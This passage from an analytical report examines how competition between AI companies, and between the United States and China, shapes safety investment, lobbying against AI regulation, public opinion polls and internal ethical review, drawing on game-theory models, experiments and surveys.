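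Most of the inputs are assumptions or come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. At that pace, a month's delay would reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.083. Impatience and shared danger could explain why a company would pass up a reduction of 0.0075, but not one as large as 0.083. In Gan's model, the contest accounts for the difference.

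The same remainder would also include anything else that makes companies hurry. For example, if executives overestimate the prize because everyone around them talks about winning, their mistake would count as part of the contest in the model. The model shows that a strong enough contest could produce the assumed speed, but not that real companies face one that strong.

Gan also found that when every company had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, but could still race, the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 54 per cent. Ethical review may therefore need the power to slow projects down as well as a larger budget.

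### When it depends on what rivals expect

In some models, the same incentives can lead either to a race or to restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two hypothetical companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

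One of their examples shows how the level of danger changes the outcome. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time. But a company that slows down alone, while its rival races, gives up growth of 1. These two figures mark the boundaries:

- If the danger is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the risk to both companies, and they race.
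- Between 0.5 and 1, slowing down together pays but slowing down alone does not. Either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.
- Above 1, a race in which both companies always go at full speed cannot last, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

At a danger of 0.9, two companies that start level each get a value of 0.4 if they keep pace with safety research and about 0.345 if they race, so both prefer restraint. But if a company has a small lead and expects its rival to race regardless, it gets only 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races too.

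Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss language, but in their model it could affect the companies' choices without changing their payoffs, provided the danger is in the middle range. If both companies constantly hear that they are in a race, each may expect the other to go at full speed, and that expectation is enough to make racing the better choice. Public talk of restraint might have the opposite effect. If the danger were low, the companies would race whatever anyone said, even if the public suffered, because the model assumes they count only their own profits.

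Distrust can keep companies from showing any restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would both stop if they trusted each other, but each suspects the other may be a type that never stops. Stopping is permanent, and each company learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If trust is too low, they race until disaster strikes, even when both would have been willing to stop.

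With one set of illustrative values from the paper, trust is low when each company puts the chance that its rival would ever stop below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the companies may either stop at once or race to disaster. Above 17 per cent, an endless race between two companies willing to stop becomes less likely as trust grows. Different values would move these thresholds. To say that China will never slow down, whatever the danger, is to make a claim about this probability. If American companies believe it and Chinese companies believe the same of them, both could be wrong and never find out.

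These models differ from Armstrong and colleagues' on whether competitors should know more about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by cutting safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can keep adjusting. If each can see what the other is developing, neither can build up a secret lead, so holding back is less risky for both. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased systems would help. In *Racing to Ruin*, more information is not always better, because a company that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may keep going until the rival stops. The effect of telling companies about their rivals' progress therefore depends on whether they can still respond in a way that makes restraint worthwhile.

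### How people behaved in a laboratory race

People may not calculate like the players in a model, so the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is useful. In it, 338 people played in pairs, choosing each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a little each round: 1 unit each if both chose the safe move, 2 each if both chose the unsafe move, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they chose differently.

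A setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The chance of one was the maximum risk for the player's group multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe move. Nine rounds was the expected length of a race. Against a rival who is always safe, a player could expect to earn:

| Maximum risk | Always safe | One unsafe round | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
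| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

At the 90 per cent maximum, a player who is always safe earns 59 units, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the tie. A player who makes one unsafe move earns 110.4, 10.4 from the rounds and the whole prize of 100 for winning by half a step. That player has a 10 per cent chance of a setback (one-ninth of 90 per cent), which reduces the expected total to about 99. A player who is always unsafe would collect 121.6 but has a 90 per cent chance of losing it all, so the expected total is about 12.

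A player can therefore gain a lot by taking a few risks against a safe rival, even when taking risks constantly would be disastrous. If both players are always unsafe, they tie, and each can expect only 27 units at the 60 per cent maximum and 7 at the 90 per cent maximum, compared with 59 if both are safe. The competition itself gives players a reason to take risks that leave both worse off, even if nobody calls it a race.

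Participants chose the unsafe move in 56 per cent of decisions after the first round, in both the 60 and the 90 per cent groups. The researchers had expected the higher risk to make people more careful. Judging by the table, one reason it did not may be that a single unsafe move is almost equally tempting in both groups. But participants in the 90 per cent group made far more than one unsafe move. Five unsafe rounds out of nine would have earned them 58 units against a safe rival, slightly less than taking no risk.

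In the 10 per cent group, participants chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the 60 per cent group is statistically significant in a simple comparison, so the level of risk may have had some effect. However, the researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results, and about 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the other group. Once the researchers took nationality and other characteristics into account, the difference was no longer significant.

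The researchers found the links to a rival's unsafe moves and to falling behind through exploratory analysis, which they did only after their original predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe response by about a third, rather than the roughly 80 per cent mentioned earlier, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later, but the evidence for this weakened when the analysis accounted for the rival's behaviour.

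Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before. Still, it is plausible that the rival's last move influences players, since people in many other experiments copy a partner's cooperation or selfishness. Such an influence would allow one company's shortcut to spread to its competitors.

The game is a poor guide to disasters that affect everyone because only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback. Players could therefore sometimes earn more by losing. At the 90 per cent maximum, a player facing a rival who was always unsafe could expect about 7 units by copying the rival's every move. A player who was instead safe once and unsafe from then on would finish half a step behind, face no risk and keep 16.6 units. A real company that came second would not be protected if the winner's AI caused a catastrophe.

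The participants were also playing for a few pounds on an online research platform, not running companies. The game labelled their options "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", so nobody could overlook the safety question. In a real company, the same choice might be discussed only as a question of when to launch.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of competition from that of race language, because every participant had a rival and read that they represented a company in a "technological race" for "technological supremacy". Only the maximum risk differed between groups. Some participants might have chosen more safely if the instructions had kept the same payoffs but described a development project with another company. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give some pairs neutral instructions and others the race version, and to include a group of people who developed the technology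 with no rival.

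## How is the race used to argue against rules, and does the argument persuade?

American companies and politicians have cited competition with China when opposing antitrust laws, privacy laws, copyright claims and safety rules for AI. They usually reason that a rule would slow American developers, that China would not face the same delay, that the United States could lose its lead as a result, and that losing the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent. The argument needs all four claims, but the people making it often defend only one or two. Most American voters seem unconvinced in polls that ask them directly, though such polls are a poor guide to what persuades legislators.

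### The argument before ChatGPT

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. According to Transformer, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his notes, which included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case senators proposed breaking up Facebook.

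The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) includes the notes along with later examples. In 2021 a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce later cited the "global race with China" against a federal privacy bill.

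These speakers assumed that Chinese companies would face no comparable rules. But China was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and had a growing body of data protection law. The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, claims only that China does regulate its companies, contrary to what the lobbyists said, and not that its laws are adequate or well enforced. President Biden also rejected the argument in his 2021 executive order on competition, which held that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

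By 2024, the race was being used to argue against mandatory safety testing. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Its opponents had made many other arguments, so the veto is not evidence that the argument about China persuaded him.

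### Who used the argument in 2025 and 2026

| Speaker | Rules opposed | Rival | Speaker's interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice President JD Vance, February 2025 | European rules on online content and personal data; "excessive" AI regulation in general | Unnamed authoritarian regimes | His government wanted to sell American AI abroad; a technology investor had funded his Senate campaign | The United States did not sign the summit's statement |
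| OpenAI, March 2025 | State AI laws; copyright limits on training data | China | It would face fewer state laws and a smaller risk from copyright lawsuits | The White House plan discouraged state AI laws |
| Google, March 2025 | State laws on frontier AI; broad disclosure requirements | Global competitors in general | The rules would apply to its own models | As for OpenAI |
| Supporters of a ban on state AI laws, mid-2025 | State AI laws, for ten years | China | Companies would deal with fewer laws; Congress would gain control over AI policy | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
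| The Trump administration's *Winning the Race*, July 2025 | Federal and state rules it considered burdensome | Global competitors, chiefly China | Several senior officials had worked for AI companies or invested in them | It became federal policy |
| President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, September 2026 | A slowdown or tighter regulation | China | American dominance in AI was a goal of their government | Congress looked unlikely to pass major AI laws before the midterm elections |

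Someone who would profit from fewer rules may still be right that a particular rule is harmful, but their interest is a reason to ask for evidence. According to the *New Yorker*, as cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

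### Vance in Paris

Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and its GDPR, which protects personal data.

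Several of his objections could be true even if the United States had no rival. He argued that small firms struggle with the legal costs of the GDPR, and that large companies may ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. The race made these objections seem more urgent and changed the standard for judging a rule. A rule that protects people at a reasonable cost might pass an ordinary test but fail if the only question is whether it helps America win.

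Near the end of the speech, in a passage quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), Vance denied that "all concerns about safety go out the window", then added that "focus matters" and that the focus now had to be on opportunity. This is framing in Entman's sense, because Vance asked listeners to give safety less attention without asking them to stop caring about it.

He then refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025). Gregory Allen, who runs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used the same rivalry to criticise this approach. He told NPR's Shivaram (2025) that overregulation was a real concern, but that abandoning safety could give China an opportunity to lead on safety.

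### What OpenAI and Google asked for

A few days before Vance's speech, the White House invited advice on a national AI plan. In March OpenAI (2025) responded with the fullest version of the argument. It complained that American states had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and proposed exempting companies that voluntarily shared information with the federal government from state laws on frontier model safety. It gave SB 1047 as an example of such laws. OpenAI argued that these laws would benefit China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

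That is a reasonable point about enforcement, particularly since anyone can download some Chinese models and run them without the developer's help. But OpenAI did not estimate how long compliance would take or how much it would reduce the American lead. It called the lead narrow and shrinking, while describing DeepSeek's R1 as at best equal to several American models. It also did not compare the burden of the state laws with the harm they might prevent.

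OpenAI made its strongest claim about copyright. It said that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, which allows some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". At the time, newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI for training its models on their work.

The company also cited international competition to argue for faster environmental permits for data centres and quicker government purchases of AI. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document. A real rivalry could matter to all these policies, but to very different degrees. Losing access to most training data might set a company back by years, while a law requiring two weeks of safety testing would delay a release by two weeks at most, so calling both a threat to America's lead hides a large difference.

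Google's submission (2025) made the same request but mentioned China only in a passage about patents. Google instead said that policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition". It asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and complained that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI while often ignoring the downsides of regulation.

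Neither OpenAI nor Google opposed safety testing itself. OpenAI wanted a federal body that would work with companies on a "purely voluntary" basis. Google asked the government to create voluntary evaluations for major risks, and suggested that other countries accept the results of tests done with a developer's home government. The dispute was about who decides whether a test happens. Under a voluntary system, a company can skip or shorten a test, and many formal models predict that it will do so when a rival is close behind.

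The White House's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, resembled these requests. It opens with the statement that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). According to Transformer, the administration called in the plan for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws.

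The resemblance does not prove that the two companies influenced the plan. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, lists 10,068 responses, and Vance had set out a similar policy in Paris before the companies submitted their responses. Meyer (2025) reported in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the largest companies disagreed about both regulation and the best way to counter China.

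### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate and, as Inside Privacy explains, revised the ban to comply with the Senate's rules. His version used federal broadband money to pressure states instead of banning enforcement outright.

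Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that 50 states "hyper-regulating AI" would have national security implications, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements published by Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, includes one supporter's claim that state-by-state regulation was "holding back the United States in the global AI race against China". Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for smaller government, warned instead that a patchwork of state laws would crush start-ups. That harm would be a reason for a single national law even if China had no AI industry.

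The ban failed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, but that margin exaggerates the race argument's defeat. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025) notes that the ban had lost nearly all its support before the vote, and senators had little reason to defend it.

Many opponents also objected for reasons unrelated to China. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, said the ban would take away states' rights. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, wanted states to be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she also said the result would let Congress write a national framework that accelerated American leadership in AI. A senator could therefore accept that the country was in a race and still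 vote against the ban.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws kept trying. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. By June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

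### When losing outweighs everything

President Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that Trump also described critics of AI as "very negative forces" who were warning of things that would not happen. Trump also said he would put guardrails in place.

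The argument that AI's dangers are imaginary is separate from the argument that slowing down means losing ground to China. If the dangers are imaginary, slowing down has no safety benefit, and the argument about China is unnecessary. If they are real, someone has to compare them with the harm of losing ground to China. Using both arguments together lets a speaker avoid that comparison.

Bessent's claim that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead implies that no safety benefit could outweigh such a loss. In a social media post in the spring of 2026, quoted by Transformer, he had described "the real threat to AI safety" as letting any other country set the global standard. Under that definition, winning is the main safety measure, and a test that slows an American company makes the world less safe. Yet Bessent was due to lead possible talks with China on AI, so strong language about a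 race does not always mean that a government refuses to negotiate.

In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He was referring to the military's own precautions, not rules for companies. Such a general ranking is hard to defend because which risk is worse depends on the system. Waiting a month to test software that schedules repairs does little harm and prevents little, while the same delay for a weapon that chooses its own targets might do more harm but prevent much more.

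Even Dario Amodei, who helped lead the call for a slowdown, wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. Speaker Johnson accepted a need for some guardrails, but he said Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety and called losing America's edge a national security threat. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the most Congress was likely to pass before the November elections was a fairly weak measure on the electricity costs of AI. Time was an obstacle as well as fear of China, since the Senate had only a week left in session.

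### Europe and China

European leaders also cite competition when they loosen rules, but they usually describe Europe as trying to catch up. At the Paris summit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, as Adamson and Madhani reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

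The Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive, but it also gave the practical reason that the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready. People can accept that reason without believing in a race. The proposal was also milder than the American ban on state laws. It would postpone the requirements, while the ban would have blocked state laws for ten years without replacing them with a federal law.

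Chinese officials and state media often reject the framing of AI as a race. When Amodei called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chen's article in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who object to a "winner-takes-all" view of AI. One analyst in the article also predicts that the United States will not be able to hold back China's progress. Leading the world in AI by 2030 remains an official Chinese goal.

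A country can consistently want to lead an industry and deny that only one country can win. But China also has an interest in rejecting the idea of a race, because American officials use it to justify restrictions on chip exports. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has observed that China is reluctant to discuss either those restrictions or safety because Americans often link the two.

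American talk of a race may weaken the case for caution in China as well. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published *Winning the Race*. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said its opening line made life very difficult for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible, since hawks in each country can quote hawks in the other.

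The race can also be used to argue for rules. Anthropic, for example, has called for tighter American restrictions on chip exports because of the rivalry with China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes the restrictions and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies accept the race framing, so it cannot by itself settle which rules make sense.

### An experiment on arms-race messages

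Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans respond to messages about an AI arms race. They surveyed 2,000 adults in 2018 and published the results the next year in a report that includes GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants read nothing more, while the others read one of three short news articles:

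- A senior national security official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and urged people to use AI for the good of all humanity.

Participants then rated how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

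Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It made people agree 27 per cent less strongly with military investment, but it did not clearly increase their support for cooperation. The official's call to stay ahead of China changed neither opinion.

A warning about the race therefore moved people more than a call to win it. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether race framing persuades, because the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The official's message may have failed because it added little to what participants had just read.

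It is also unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, since both mentioned catastrophic war. People may have responded to the speaker or to the appeal to common humanity, or the result may be due to chance. The experiment included six comparisons between people who read a message and the group that read none. If no message had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

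Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not about safety rules for American companies. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Except for those who had read Musk's warning, participants did not tend to see investing against China and cooperating with it as alternatives.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Some recent polls asked how important American leadership in AI is without mentioning a trade-off. These came from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and the non-partisan Pew Research Center, in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Others presented a trade-off and made people choose. These came from Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, whose results appear in Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety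 (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and from the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger AI safety policy and published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the US leads the world in AI? | 72% answered 6 or more; 37% answered 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US is the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
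| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if the lead may go to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards; 8% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Should states be able to regulate AI? | 50% until Congress acts; 20% indefinitely; 16% not at all |

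Support for American leadership may not have dropped from the RAND poll to the Pew poll. An answer of 6 out of 10 is only just above the middle of RAND's scale, and might correspond to "somewhat important" on Pew's. Adding the people who chose "somewhat important" to Pew's 43 per cent gives 77 per cent, close to RAND's 72.

RAND's survey does not support its conclusion that Americans regard winning the race as a top national priority, because respondents did not have to rank AI against anything else. Someone who rated AI leadership 10 out of 10 might have rated cheaper health care 10 as well.

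Americans also disagree with the president about who is ahead. In the Pew survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent called them about equal and 33 per cent were unsure. A politician who warns that rules would make America lose its lead is therefore appealing to a belief that few Americans hold. A warning about falling further behind could still persuade those who think China is ahead.

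Change Research put the argument against rules to voters most directly. More Republicans supported stricter regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned that America might lose its lead to China, although they were less favourable than Democrats or independents. In an earlier Change Research poll of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, majorities supported stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. Majorities also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

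There is more reason to be cautious about the AI Policy Institute's figure of 78 per cent. The institute drew its sample from online panels that people choose to join, and the margin of error was 4.2 percentage points. The option in favour of standards also mentioned preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, while the other option left responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few people would choose the second option after reading the first. When the institute asked only whether people supported federal national security testing of the most capable models, 59 per cent did and 23 per cent did not.

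The poll's question about who decides is closer to the dispute over the companies' proposals. Sixty-five per cent wanted the government to require a review of the most capable models, while 22 per cent preferred a voluntary review, roughly what OpenAI and Google had asked for. Among voters aged 18 to 34, only half wanted the review to be required.

The answers also depended on the options offered. When asked to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 63 per cent preferred the ban. Support for the ban fell to 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory standards. A poll that offers only "strict rules" or "keep the lead" may likewise miss people who would prefer a lighter rule with little effect on the lead.

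*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll with a similar result. The Human Artistry Campaign commissioned the poll. This coalition of creative organisations wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, so its members have as clear an interest in the result as OpenAI has in weaker limits on training data.

### Wanting the lead and the rules

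It makes sense for someone to care a great deal about leading in AI and still prefer stricter rules, because rules might reduce the chance of leading only slightly. Suppose a voter puts the value of American leadership at 10 and the value of safety rules at 3. If rules would reduce the chance of leading by *q*, their expected cost is 10*q*, and the voter should support them as long as

3 > 10*q*.

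The voter would therefore support the rules unless they cut the chance of leading by more than 30 percentage points. Supporters of the race argument need to show both that leadership matters and that the rules would seriously endanger it. Abiri disputes the second claim.

Other voters may not think they have to choose. They may think safer products would help American companies win customers, or that China will have to regulate its own AI. Some may want America to lead only if the technology is under control. The AI Policy Institute found that 77 per cent of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation and 74 per cent wanted to keep advanced AI from America's adversaries, so at least half of Republicans must have held both views.

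### What would show that the argument persuades

None of these polls tests the effect of race framing. Change Research mentioned China to everyone who answered its question, so we cannot know whether support for rules would have been higher without the mention. If, for example, support for a rule fell from 75 to 60 per cent when people heard about China, the argument would have persuaded many people even though most still supported the rule.

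A better test would randomly divide people into two groups and ask both about the same specific rule, such as a compulsory six-week safety test before release. Only one group would read that the rule might help China catch up, so the difference between their answers would measure the argument's effect. A third group could read about competition between two American companies, which would help separate fear of losing from feelings about China.

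Such an experiment would still show little about how legislators respond to the argument. Voters can support rules in a poll without caring enough to punish a politician who blocks them, and 74 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. Legislators also hear from party leaders, donors and national security officials. Leading the Future, a group launched in August 2025 by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry. One of its stated aims is to oppose policies that help China gain superiority in AI.

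People who work in Washington may well think the argument works. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks told Transformer. But the Senate removed the ban on state laws despite warnings about China, and Congress has often failed to pass technology laws for other reasons. Researchers could test how much the argument matters by sending legislators' offices the same summary of a safety bill, mentioning China in only half of the letters, and comparing the replies. They would also need to track the votes, since a legislator may praise a bill in a letter and then vote against it.

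## What happens to ethical review inside AI companies under competition?

Competition tends to weaken ethical review inside AI companies, but seldom leads them to abolish it. Companies give reviewers less time, let executives overrule them, or promise less than before. Staff describe strong pressure to launch, but much of it comes from promotions, targets and investors, and some of it predates the competition over chatbots. A few companies have openly cited rivals when weakening a safety commitment, though some of them have also delayed or restricted a product for safety while rivals were close.

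### Promotions depend on launches

Product managers decide what a software team works on and when, so ethics reviewers often need their cooperation. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, about half of them American. All of them used generative AI in their products or their daily work.

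An interviewee the researchers call Jae said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A reviewer who delays a launch may therefore also delay a manager's promotion. In the survey, 37.0 per cent of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, and 46.2 per cent named a lack of resources or tools.

A lack of clarity about what responsibility means was by far the most common obstacle, at 76.6 per cent. But 27.4 per cent of respondents chose "none" when asked about obstacles, and the two figures add up to 104 per cent, so either some people gave contradictory answers or the published table contains a mistake.

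Staff were also unclear about who made ethical decisions. In earlier studies, engineers and ethics specialists described product managers as gatekeepers who could approve or stop a product. The product managers themselves thought that their bosses made the ethical decisions and that their own job was to apply the standards. Some assumed that another team had already checked. One, Peter, trusted that colleagues had approved a tool because so many teams had to look at a product before it reached the market. If everyone assumes this, a product can pass through many teams without anyone reviewing it.

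About 80 per cent of respondents had adopted at least one responsible practice, usually one that required few resources. Protecting private data was the most common, at 46.9 per cent. Only 25.4 per cent had audited an AI tool, and 14.2 per cent had done adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

The survey is better evidence about ordinary companies that use AI than about frontier companies. Only a fifth of the respondents worked in information technology, and others worked in manufacturing, retail or finance. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarise meetings has little reason to run adversarial tests on it first. The survey therefore does not show that 86 per cent of AI developers skip adversarial testing.

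### How much a committed leadership matters

Respondents were more likely to report each of the eight practices in the survey if they said their leaders were committed to responsible AI, or if their employers had ethical principles or a policy on generative AI. Clear incentives had a statistically significant link with six of the practices, including audits and adversarial testing, but not with protecting data or documenting how a system works. This may be because an audit takes more money, time and people than a task like reading a privacy policy.

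Smith and colleagues write that such conditions made some practices up to fourteen times more likely, which overstates the effect. Their figures are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 10 per cent chance means odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. If *p* is the chance without a policy and *R* is the odds ratio, the chance with a policy is

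*Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*).

The largest odds ratio in the study, 14.44, links a policy on generative AI with adversarial testing. The largest for leadership is 4.42. With invented starting chances, they work out as follows:

| Odds ratio | Chance without the condition | Chance with it | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.44 | 5% | 43% | 8.6 |
| 14.44 | 10% | 62% | 6.2 |
| 4.42 | 10% | 33% | 3.3 |
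| 4.42 | 40% | 75% | 1.9 |

An odds ratio approximates how many times as likely a practice is only when the practice is rare both with and without the condition. The effects would still be large, but the estimate of 14.44 is imprecise because only about 43 people in the survey had done adversarial testing.

The survey also cannot show that leadership caused the difference. Respondents described their own conduct as well as their employer, and a conscientious person may be more likely both to test a system and to notice that a policy exists. Google funded the research, and an unnamed large technology company helped recruit the interviewees.

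The main gap in this evidence on competition is that the researchers did not compare companies with many rivals to companies with few. Interviewees talked about pressure to reach the market quickly, but a company with no serious rival could also create that pressure by promoting people for launching products.

### The same complaints before ChatGPT

Two older studies suggest that much of this pressure does not depend on the current AI race. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21 of them. The survey closed in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

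Employers readily addressed concerns that matched their own interests. After several widely publicised crane accidents, one engineer reported an error in crane safety software, and the company investigated at once. Another worried that an app would track employees outside working hours and proposed switching off the tracking when they left the site. The manager agreed about the privacy problem but rejected the solution as too much work.

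Refusal sometimes succeeded. An engineer who feared that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told a manager, "you are going to have to write me up or fire me". The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. But refusing takes confidence and often savings, and engineers with dependants, debts or a visa tied to their job had more to lose.

Widder and colleagues looked for people who already had ethical concerns, and many did not work on AI, so the study does not show how common such conflicts are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey that gives a rough idea. More than half of the 421 developers who took part in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Some may never have raised a concern, so their regret does not show that a review failed.

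*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people connected to the work of making AI more responsible. Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date, which senior managers often chose to beat investors' expectations. Product teams also tended to ask for a review after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive and the deadline was close. Reviews that began at the design stage went better.

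Company targets made the problem worse. One interviewee, James, had interned at a company that measured success by how much people used its products. James's team could recommend limiting a feature only if it had convincing evidence that the company would otherwise lose more money than the limit would cost. James never saw anyone find such evidence. The team faced the same reversed burden of proof as NASA's engineers, but had to measure harm in money.

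Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that reviewers relied on. James had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, Kate, got results by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering to help teams make a better product. Kate's method works when an ethical problem is also a quality problem, but reviewers can't use it to argue against a product that works well and harms people. It may also encourage ethical fading, in which people stop noticing the moral side of a decision.

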